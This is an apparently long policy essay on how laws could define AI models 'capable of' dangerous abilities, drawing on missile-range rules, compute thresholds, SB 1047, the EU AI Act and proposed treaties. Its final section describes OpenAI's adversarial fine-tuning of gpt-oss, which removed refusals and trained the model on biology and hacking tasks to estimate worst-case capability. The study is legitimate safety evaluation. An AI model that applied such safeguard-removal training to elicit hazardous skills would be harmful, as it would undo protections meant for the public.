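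With a payload of 500 kg, the rocket's mass is 4,500 kg at launch and 2,000 kg once its fuel is spent, so its final speed is about 1,865 metres per second and its range is about 355 km. A seller could honestly describe the rocket as one that carries a tonne for 259 km. On these figures it still belongs in the strictest category, even if no one has ever launched it with the lighter load. Allowing for air resistance, and for gravity while the engine burns, would lower both ranges but would not change the method.

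The calculation can also show that a rocket lacks the forbidden capability. If the tanks held only 1,000 kg of propellant, the rocket would carry 500 kg about 89 km. The simplified method leaves out the losses, so the true range would be even shorter, and no choice of trajectory would bring it near 300 km. The owner can prove this on one sheet of paper, without a launch. No test can give the owner of a 7-billion-parameter model this kind of proof.

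The MTCR also measures a missile's capability with its design held fixed. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq lengthened Soviet Scud missiles and lightened their warheads, which roughly doubled their range. Under the Annex's definition, the longer missile is a different system with its own range. If "capable of" included everything engineers could build from a given rocket, it would cover small sounding rockets and perhaps fireworks. To deal with rebuilding, MTCR (2017) also places rocket stages, engines, guidance systems and the production facilities for complete systems in the strictest category.

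### What carries over to AI models

Some of the missile rules would carry over to AI quite directly. Ignoring operational restrictions corresponds to testing a model without its refusals or its website's filter. Just as the missile rules assume a standard atmosphere and the best trajectory, a regulator could fix the tools, time and number of attempts and then ask for the best result. More attempts can make up for lower reliability, somewhat as a missile can trade payload for range, so a rule that fixed only the success rate on a single attempt would be easy to get around.

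The calculation has no equivalent for AI, because no accepted formula uses a model's parameter count, training compute and data to predict the dangerous things it could do, either now or after further training. The closest is the curve Xiao and colleagues fitted between size and benchmark scores, but it describes one series of models trained in one way, and other models of the same size have very different scores. A benchmark score is also far from an ability such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.

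Engineers can find a rocket's best trajectory because they know the forces on it. Nobody knows the best training procedure for a model, and the limit on how many facts a network can store rules out a capability only in very small networks. A regulator who wanted a calculable rule would have to use something else, such as parameter count or training compute. Those quantities are more like the weight of a rocket's propellant than its range.

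### Use, transfer and possession

Neither the telephone law nor the missile agreement punishes anyone merely for having the device. The Act restricts calls, so a company may own an autodialer. MTCR partners restrain transfers but may keep missiles of their own. Governments put the MTCR's limits into their own export laws. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), for example, lists the MTCR's 2024 Annex among the sources of changes to the European Union's control list.

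Congress relied on this difference when it chose the word "capacity". Industry representatives had warned that the word was too broad and asked for a definition based on actual use. In its report, the House committee acknowledged the concern that the definition might cover "mere ownership of office computers", but replied that the bill would restrict only the active use of such equipment to deliver automatically dialed, prerecorded sales calls. The Second Circuit, which recounts this history in *King*, calls the solution incomplete because the bill also restricted calls to mobile phones, apparently whether or not they used a recorded voice. The idea was still sound, because a very broad definition does little harm if the duty begins only when somebody uses the dangerous function.

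An AI law could work the same way. If it banned using any model capable of C to do C, it would hardly matter that "capable" covered almost every large model, because the owner of M could still use it to translate letters. But a ban on possessing models capable of C would make M illegal even while its weights sat unused on a disk. Under the widest reading of "capable", this ban would reach further than either the FCC's ruling or the missile agreement.

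The drawback of a rule on use is that it applies late, perhaps only after the harm, and someone has to prove the use. An unwanted call leaves a record on the recipient's phone, but running a downloaded model on a private computer may leave no record that anyone else can see. The FCC's worry about proving which function a caller used would therefore be more serious for AI than it was for telephones.

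## Whether the standard adds anything to a compute or parameter limit

Several governments have tried to write rules about what an AI model could become. They had no formula for calculating this, as there is for a rocket's range, and most of their drafts relied on a count of operations or parameters.

### Potential capability in drafts and orders

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, whether or not they do. They chose that word because many of the safety measures they recommend have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They accepted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and looked for a better one in an appendix.

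"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that a developer should be able to find out whether the law covers a planned model before training it. The definition therefore has to use facts available in advance, such as the data, algorithms and compute. But no rigorous method predicts from these facts whether a model will be dangerous, and the paper makes no definite recommendation. Its simplest option treats any model trained on broad data with more than some amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as having the potential for dangerous capabilities.

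Another option is to cover only models likely to outperform the most capable ones that regulators already know to be safe. But a new model can use less compute and data than a safe one and still be more dangerous, because its developer found a better algorithm. Regulators would have to work out which differences matter, often from information that companies guard closely. Since any definition will probably cover some harmless models, Anderljung and colleagues also want a clear exemption for small developers and universities, and their example is again a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

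The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performed well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Safeguards for users did not exempt a model. The word "easily" implies some limit on effort, though the order gave no figure. A model also had to have broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters.

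Companies needed a more definite rule to know when to report to the government, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until the Secretary did so, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Model M, with 70 billion parameters, is large enough for the definition. But it was trained with only 10^25 operations, so its developer would not have had to report it unless the training data were mainly biological sequences.

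The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computing power to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the Secretary defined those capabilities, any model counted as having them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a fast-linked cluster of machines able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The test did not depend on whether a model could help with hacking, so a model trained only on poetry would have met it if its training used enough compute on such a cluster.

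This is the clearest case of a government writing "potential capabilities" and then defining them as an amount of compute. Because the definition was a stopgap, it shows only that officials had no better one ready, not that none was possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

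### California's attempt

Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 came closer to a standard of merely possible capability. The version he introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The next test was whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it.

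Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. It had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications "by any means", including additional training, and to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. The bill did not limit how much additional training the developer had to consider. If the bill were read literally, no honest developer could have signed the certificate. A court would probably have relied on the word "reasonably" to avoid that result, but it would have had to decide how much training was reasonable.

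The draft was less severe than a ban on merely possible capability in two ways. A developer that could not sign could still train the model if it protected the weights, could shut the model down and followed a written safety plan, unless an unreasonable risk of severe harm remained. A developer could also clear a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already cleared, or than one outside the law that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer could therefore clear an expensive model with poor results, which would be impossible under the widest standard.

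The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives Wiener's reason for choosing 10^26 FLOP. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 FLOP, and tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to start testing when developers went well beyond that. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the figure would be obsolete within a year and was both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The committee itself complained that the bill did not make clear who would choose the benchmarks.

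By the time the bill passed in August, legislators had removed both the benchmark test and the definition of hazardous capability. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. What a model might become after further training affected only the developer's duties, not whether the bill covered the model. A developer's testing procedure had to address the risk that somebody would modify the model and cause severe harm with it.

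The bill's $100 million cost condition would probably have made the rule looser as dangerous models became cheaper to make. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more. If the price of computing halved, a run of that size would cost about $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it, so the effective limit would rise to about 2 × 10^26. Meanwhile, better training methods would make models more capable for the same amount of compute. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted upwards for inflation.

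Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, attributes the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his message, in which he asked whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The hazardous-capability test that legislators had removed was closer to the second approach, but even that test had applied only to models already over a compute or benchmark threshold.

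### The thresholds now in force

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Model M, at exactly 10^25, falls just outside this presumption, and any further training by its developer would bring it in. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to be above the threshold at the end of 2024, when no known model had exceeded 10^26. The threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

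Article 52 sets out how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include parameter count, data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The criteria also include how well the model can adapt to new, distinct tasks, so the Act does consider potential capability, as one factor among many.

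The presumption is workable because a developer can test it by comparing its model's present abilities with those of the leading models. No evidence could rebut a presumption about all possible future training.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also uses 10^26. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model, or trained to imitate it, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

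In the EU and California, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold mostly has to test it, publish safety plans and report incidents. If the model is weak, the developer does some unnecessary work. Under a law that banned every model above the threshold, the developer would lose it. So a rough proxy for capability may be accurate enough for deciding which developers to inspect but much too rough for deciding which models people may own.

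The White House's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. The order does not specify a number of operations or parameters. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not allow this process to be used to create a mandatory licence.

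This shows that a government can at least begin to write a rule around tested ability. Voluntary participation makes this easier, since nobody loses a model because of an unclear boundary. The order left agencies to define the threshold by 1 August. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are narrow. It also reports that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. If a government can act against one model because of abilities it has shown, it has less need for a definition that covers every large model.

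### Four models under five rules

Some invented models show how these approaches differ. The first has 200 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it is weak because its developer chose the training data badly. A competent team has failed to bring out capability C with 10^23 FLOP of further training. The second has capability C. It has 30 billion parameters and took only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, because its developer distilled it from a larger model that also has C. The third is a weather model with 70 billion parameters that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It was never trained on text, although its inputs and outputs could encode text.

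The fourth model has 7 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It fails the test for C with one attempt at each task, but passes if its user runs each task 1,000 times and a program picks out the successful attempts.

The table shows which models each rule covers, with a compute limit of 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU. Here, a capability is reasonably elicitable if 10^23 FLOP of further training could bring it out.

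| Rule | Large and weak | Small and distilled | Large weather model | Small, with heavy computation at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | No | Yes | No | Depends on the test |
| Reasonably elicitable capability | Probably not | Yes | Almost certainly not | Depends on the test |
| Merely possible capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the test |
| 30 billion parameters or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
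| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |

These models are hard cases for a compute limit, which covers the two that can't do C and misses the two that can. For most models, ability rises with training compute, and a compute limit looks much more sensible.

Merely possible capability gives the same answers as a limit of 30 billion parameters for the first three models. The answer for the fourth depends on the test for C. If the test allows 1,000 attempts, the model passes without more training, so all three capability standards cover it. The smallest size known to be enough for C and the equivalent parameter limit then both drop to 7 billion parameters. If the test allows one attempt, the model fails, and nobody has shown that more training would help. It does not matter in either case that the widest standard puts no limit on training.

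The existing laws can also handle the false positives that the widest standard would remove. The developer of the weak model could use the EU's rebuttal procedure, or could have used the comparison with weaker models in California's first draft. The weather model would probably fall outside both the AI Act, which applies these duties to general-purpose models, and the 2023 order, which covered only models trained on broad data. Adding "general-purpose" to a ban on merely possible capability would exclude the weather model only if the term described the model as it is now, because some training could make it general-purpose too.

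A limit of 30 billion parameters would also cover models trained with far less compute than any of the general compute thresholds in these laws. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens of training data per parameter make efficient use of a training budget. A developer could therefore train a 30-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 30 billion × 600 billion). That is roughly one-ninetieth of the EU's threshold and one nine-hundredth of California's. A legislature that adopted the widest standard thinking it roughly matched those thresholds would cover many more models than it expected.

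A parameter limit is easier to check than a compute limit. An inspector who finds a file of weights can count its parameters in minutes, but can't tell from the weights how many operations were used in training. For that, the inspector would need the developer's records or an estimate. This matters more for a ban on possession than for a reporting rule, since the person holding the file may have downloaded it and not have those records.

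### What training compute misses

Compute is a popular threshold for good reasons. Anderljung and colleagues point out that it is simple and objective, that developers can estimate it from a training plan, and that whoever can afford a lot of it can usually afford to comply with regulation. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, adds that auditors can check it afterwards and compare it between companies. According to the article, the most advanced abilities are still likely to come from the developers that spend the most on compute. On this view, a threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look without predicting exactly what each can do.

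However, the relationship between compute and ability has been changing. Sara Hooker, one of the 24 researchers behind the 2023 proposal, published a criticism of compute thresholds the following year. Ansari summarises her as arguing that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. The fall in the model size needed for a given benchmark score, which Xiao and colleagues measured, is an example of this instability. A threshold that covers only the leading models in one year will, a few years later, also cover models far behind the new leaders, and will miss small models that have caught up with the old ones.

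When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, the initial training run accounted for 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning training then showed that some training operations bring much larger gains than others, as in the step from GPT-4o to o1. The article estimates that GPT-4o's score on hard science questions would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on extending the model's initial run instead.

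Some of this problem should correct itself as reasoning training takes up a larger share of compute. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for initial training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of initial training compute and grew tenfold in five months, it would reach about half of initial training compute. Rules that add up all training compute would include it. A fixed threshold would still treat all operations equally, although an operation in reasoning training may contribute more to the model's abilities.

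A clause on merely possible capability would have covered GPT-4o before anyone gave it reasoning training, if the model was large enough. But it would also have covered every other model of that size, including those no one ever improved, so a regulator could not have used it to tell which model was about to become much more capable.

Distillation lets developers produce a strong model without most of the compute behind it being counted. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters, for about 3% of the compute. Rules usually count only the operations used to train the smaller model. Training on text written by another model raises a similar issue. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but the 2023 executive order didn't.

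Pistillo and Villalobos propose to correct for this by assuming that building on an existing model saves up to ten times the compute. The distilled model in the table took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would count as up to 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the EU's limit. The correction is crude, because it rests on experiments that weren't designed to measure the saving, and it would sometimes cover a distilled model that had learned little. But it would cover this model, as a merely-possible clause would, without covering small models trained with little compute. A rule on demonstrated capability would cover the distilled model without any correction, since the model already does C.

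Computation during use is harder to deal with because it involves no training. None of the three threshold regimes that Ansari surveys, in the EU, the United States and the UK, accounts for it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times more computation than is efficient usually cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. By that estimate, on tasks where extra attempts help, the 7-billion-parameter model in the table could perform like a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's limit.

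The extra compute is small for someone who needs only a few answers. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from this model takes about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and 1,000 attempts take 1.4 × 10^16. A data-centre chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second would need at least 14 seconds for all 1,000 attempts. An attacker looking for one flaw in one program would hardly notice this, but a thousandfold increase in compute would be ruinous for a company serving millions of customers.

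Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put this in a wider class of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. They cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, once researchers found a good way to combine its attempts. Software around a model can also add abilities. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. A government could also combine a model with classified data or specialised equipment that the model's developer has never seen.

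The paper comes mostly from people at Google DeepMind, which has some interest in regulation that extends beyond the companies that train models. Its examples are real, though, and it proposes keeping rules on models and adding rules on the systems, companies and cloud services that use them.

A merely-possible clause does little to cover these gains, because it removes only the limit on training, and the gains come from computing time, software and equipment. A legislature could write a broader clause, covering whatever a model could do after any training, with any tools and any amount of computation. The smallest size that qualifies would then fall further, since even quite small models improve when they can make many attempts and look things up. Classified data is the exception, because a model could train on it, so the widest standard does cover what M might learn from a secret archive.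 But the developer can't test for that without the archive, and the government that holds it could presumably choose not to use it without banning everyone's models.

### The case for an open-ended clause

A supporter of the widest standard could concede that it works much like a parameter limit and still prefer it to a fixed number, because it adjusts without waiting for a legislature to amend the law. The final version of SB 1047 passed in August 2024 and gave the state agency until January 2027, about 28 months later, to issue its first update. If the model size needed for a given ability halves every 11 months, it falls almost sixfold in that time. If it halves every 3.5 months, it falls 256-fold. A ban on models that could be made to do C, however much training that took, would cover smaller models as soon as new methods made their size sufficient for C.

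A published limit also encourages evasion, since a developer can stop just below it, for example at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, observes that the EU's threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them any safer. Anderljung and colleagues describe another route, in which a developer publishes a model below the threshold and another company trains it further, taking the combined compute above the line. A developer can't aim just below a limit whose position is unknown, so a cautious one would leave a wide margin.

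The clause would also shift the burden of proof. Developers know what data they used, how many operations they ran and which tests they skipped, while a regulator sees at most the finished model. If the state has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer benefits from keeping poor records. A presumption that every large model is dangerous would put the burden on the developer, who has the information.

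I think these are the reasons that would actually persuade a legislator, and the worry about slow updating is the strongest of them.

### Notice, enforcement and updating

People bound by a limit that moves by itself can't tell where it is. They can see that it has changed only when another company succeeds with a smaller model. In the United States, this could be a constitutional problem for a criminal ban. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that raised penalties for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then decide how much risk it carried. The Court held that this failed to give people fair notice and invited arbitrary enforcement.

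The comparison with *Johnson* is imperfect. "Some training could produce C" is fairly precise, since a model either meets it or doesn't, though it is hard to find out which. The Court also made clear that laws may ask juries to judge the risk of what a person actually did, and a legislature might say that owning a large model is actual conduct. But the central element of the crime would still be a hypothetical event, and defence lawyers would certainly cite *Johnson*.

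Because the clause would cover almost every large model, officials would also have to choose whom to prosecute. If they pursued only developers who were careless with dangerous models, they would be applying a different criterion, such as evidence from tests or a developer's security record, and the law could have stated that criterion openly. They might instead pursue a competitor of a favoured company, or a laboratory that had criticised the government. The developer would have little defence in court, since its model would meet the definition. A numerical limit gives officials less room to single out developers in this way, because everyone can see which models are over it.

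Drafters can make a compute limit update automatically. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that decays by a formula based on how new models perform on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. If the compute needed for a given score fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. The government could publish the new figure every few months, and a developer could look it up before starting a training run.

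The rule would soon reach small companies and some universities, because a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would cost a little over $1 million at the 2023 prices behind the estimate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. Developers could also distort the formula by training on the benchmarks. Epoch AI doubts that simple updates are enough. Adjusting the number would work if better initial training were the only change, but developers are adding new kinds of training whose effects nobody can yet convert into a common unit. The widest standard avoids the conversion only because it ignores how much compute a capability would take. It would also reach small companies, and sooner, because it sets no minimum cost.

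A rule with a numerical limit can also have the other two advantages. New York's first version covered distilled models, and California now counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. For models that others might push over the threshold, Anderljung and colleagues suggest light requirements on publishing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these requirements would start between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and would cover Model M. Tax authorities have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold, so a rule against splitting a training run for that purpose would be familiar to lawyers.

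The AI Act already shifts the burden of proof, and does so for a claim that developers can test. Regulators could also require good records directly, so that a developer who kept none would lose the benefit of the doubt. No numerical threshold can match the clause's reach over methods that nobody has invented yet. A new training method might let a model far below every threshold do something terrible. The clause would already cover that model if it was large enough, whereas an agency relying on thresholds would have to notice the method first. But the clause would cover thousands of harmless models on the same terms, so officials would still have to notice the method before they knew which model to worry about.

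## Bounded versions of the standard and the uses that remain

A limit on effort would stop a clause on merely possible capability from treating harmless and dangerous models alike. In the running example, suppose the limit is 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of M's training compute. M is unlawful because 5 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to bring it to C. A blank network of M's size is lawful, and the 200-billion-parameter model with badly chosen training data probably is too.

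With the limit, the clause becomes a version of the reasonably elicitable capability standard. Whether a model is lawful then depends on what it has learned, and its owner can gather evidence by testing it. Developers also gain a reason to make their models harder to adapt. If filtering the training data raised the minimum compute needed to bring M to C from 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, M would become lawful. The limit also gives a numerical answer to the D.C. Circuit's question about telephones, how much it takes to turn a device into the forbidden kind.

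### How high the limit can go

A cautious legislator might find 1% too low and choose one third. For M that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 83% of the from-scratch compute for C, so the blank network still falls narrowly outside the clause. Now suppose someone finds a training method that halves the from-scratch compute to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the limit, so the owner of any large enough network could reach C within the limit without using anything the network had learned. The clause would again cover every large model, along with files of random numbers, even though its text had not changed.

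A limit E therefore separates models by what they have learned only while E is below S(C), the from-scratch compute. S(C) falls as training methods improve, so a fixed E eventually stops working. If S(C) fell to a third of its previous level each year, the one-third limit would stop working after about two months and the 1% limit after about three years and four months.

Legislators can set the limit according to how often they expect to revise it. If they revise it yearly, S(C) falls threefold between revisions, so the limit for C has to start below 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. SB 1047 allowed about 28 months before its first update. Over that time S(C) would fall about thirteenfold, so the limit would have to start below 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A careful drafter would go well below these figures, because S(C) is itself uncertain. In the example, 4 × 10^24 FLOP is only the compute used to train the smallest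 model known to show C. A smaller training run may be enough, and a company may already have done one privately.

Like the 1% definition, a limit set as a share of each model's own training compute fails for very large models. A limit of one third fails at a much smaller size, for any model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can avoid this by setting a single compute limit for each capability and lowering it as S(C) falls.

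A limit can also be too low to cover the people the legislature wants to stop. At the 2023 price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, an attacker with $1 million could buy 10^24 FLOP, ten times the 1% limit. To cover this attacker, the limit has to be at least 10^24 FLOP and still below 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If S(C) falls to a third of its value each year, that gap closes in about 15 months. After that, an attacker with the right data and skill could make a model with C without using M. A ban on M would no longer stop that attacker, and the law would have to control computing power or data directly.

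### Limits on further training in existing texts

Several laws and proposals already contain a figure for further training, though for other purposes. In the vetoed SB 1047, for example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP separated a new covered model from a "covered model derivative", such as a copy fine-tuned with less compute than that. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning apparently didn't count at all if the starting model was below the main threshold of 10^26. On that reading, a company could have kept training M well past 10^26 FLOP in total without the bill covering it.

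Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission expects a modification of that size to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risk. It set the threshold as a share of the original compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed figure would favour people who modify small ones. It accepts that few modifications reach one third at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act.

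A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. M is just outside the presumption of systemic risk. Unless the Commission had individually designated M as having systemic risk, a company that knew M's training compute could use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, while a company that couldn't find out or estimate it would become one at a hundredth of that amount.

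One of the Commission's reasons bears directly on potential capability. It thinks the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above one third will change the risk. This suggests that providers ought to consider smaller modifications, with one third as the upper limit. The Commission doesn't draw that inference, which would set a very demanding standard.

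Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it uses 15% as much compute as the original training. To tell ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that produces a detectable gain in general ability, which they took to be a 2% fall in the model's prediction error. Under a widely used formula, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144 times the compute. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

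This is a sensible way to choose a number, but it measures general ability, and a run aimed at one skill can improve that skill much more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

A fourth figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on any existing model, including models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models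 had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think states can't stop people from using the downloadable models but can stop them from making large changes to them.

The table applies the four figures to M and compares them with the 4 × 10^24 FLOP needed to reach C from scratch. SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to M, so its row gives only the comparison.

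| Text | Limit for M, in FLOP | Share of from-scratch compute for C | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 750% | Decide when a modified copy counts as a new covered model |
| European Commission guidelines | 3.3 × 10^24 | 83% | Decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.5 × 10^24 | 38% | Decide when fine-tuning counts towards a threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | 2.5% | Prevent large changes to existing models |

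If a drafter used the Californian figure to define what a model "could" do, the standard would again be unlimited, at least for C. The European figure would work for a couple of months. Both figures were written to decide who fills in the paperwork for a modified model, which is a different problem from deciding which models people may keep, so these results are not faults in the original rules.

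The treaty's figure suits the purpose best, partly because it limits the people who train models. Nobody has to decide what M could become, because the further training is illegal. The draft also suggests a way to choose E, which is to work out how much training somebody could do in secret. It would leave unmonitored only clusters of up to 16 H100s, or the same total computing power in other chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^22 operations in about a week, 10^23 in about ten weeks and 5 × 10^23 in a year. It would need eight years to reach C from scratch. If a strong team failed to bring C out of M with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the parties would have some assurance that a year of secret work on one such cluster would also fail.

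That assurance depends on finding the larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^24 operations in under five days, and a site a tenth of that size would need about seven weeks. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, more actors can break an agreement from smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips. Regulators can therefore keep lowering the legal limit long after they lose the ability to enforce it.

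### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, in which its researchers acted as attackers, is an example of a test with limited effort. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". With a few definitions, that phrase could almost serve as a statute on reasonably elicitable capability.

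Wallace and colleagues defined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of further training but could not make a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That assumption has the same role as the condition that E stay below S(C). If attackers could train an equally good model themselves, it would matter little whether they had gpt-oss. The assumption is also less secure than it looks. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $5 million at 2023 prices. The attacker's budget covers that, so the attacker probably lacks expertise, data and money for failed attempts.

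The team began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The biology training then included finding errors that o3 had planted in laboratory protocols. The hacking training used 264 exercises, and the team blocked the websites that held the solutions.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and with leading open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The claim that it fell short of o3 in biology therefore rests on OpenAI's internal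 tests.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored zero unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training.

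The study left gaps even within its own budget. The researchers had little specialist data, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. They also didn't train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, and they acknowledge that this might have improved it. There is indirect evidence that the gain would be small. OpenAI's o4-mini has about the same general ability as gpt-oss and was trained on more complete biology data, yet the two did about equally well in biology.

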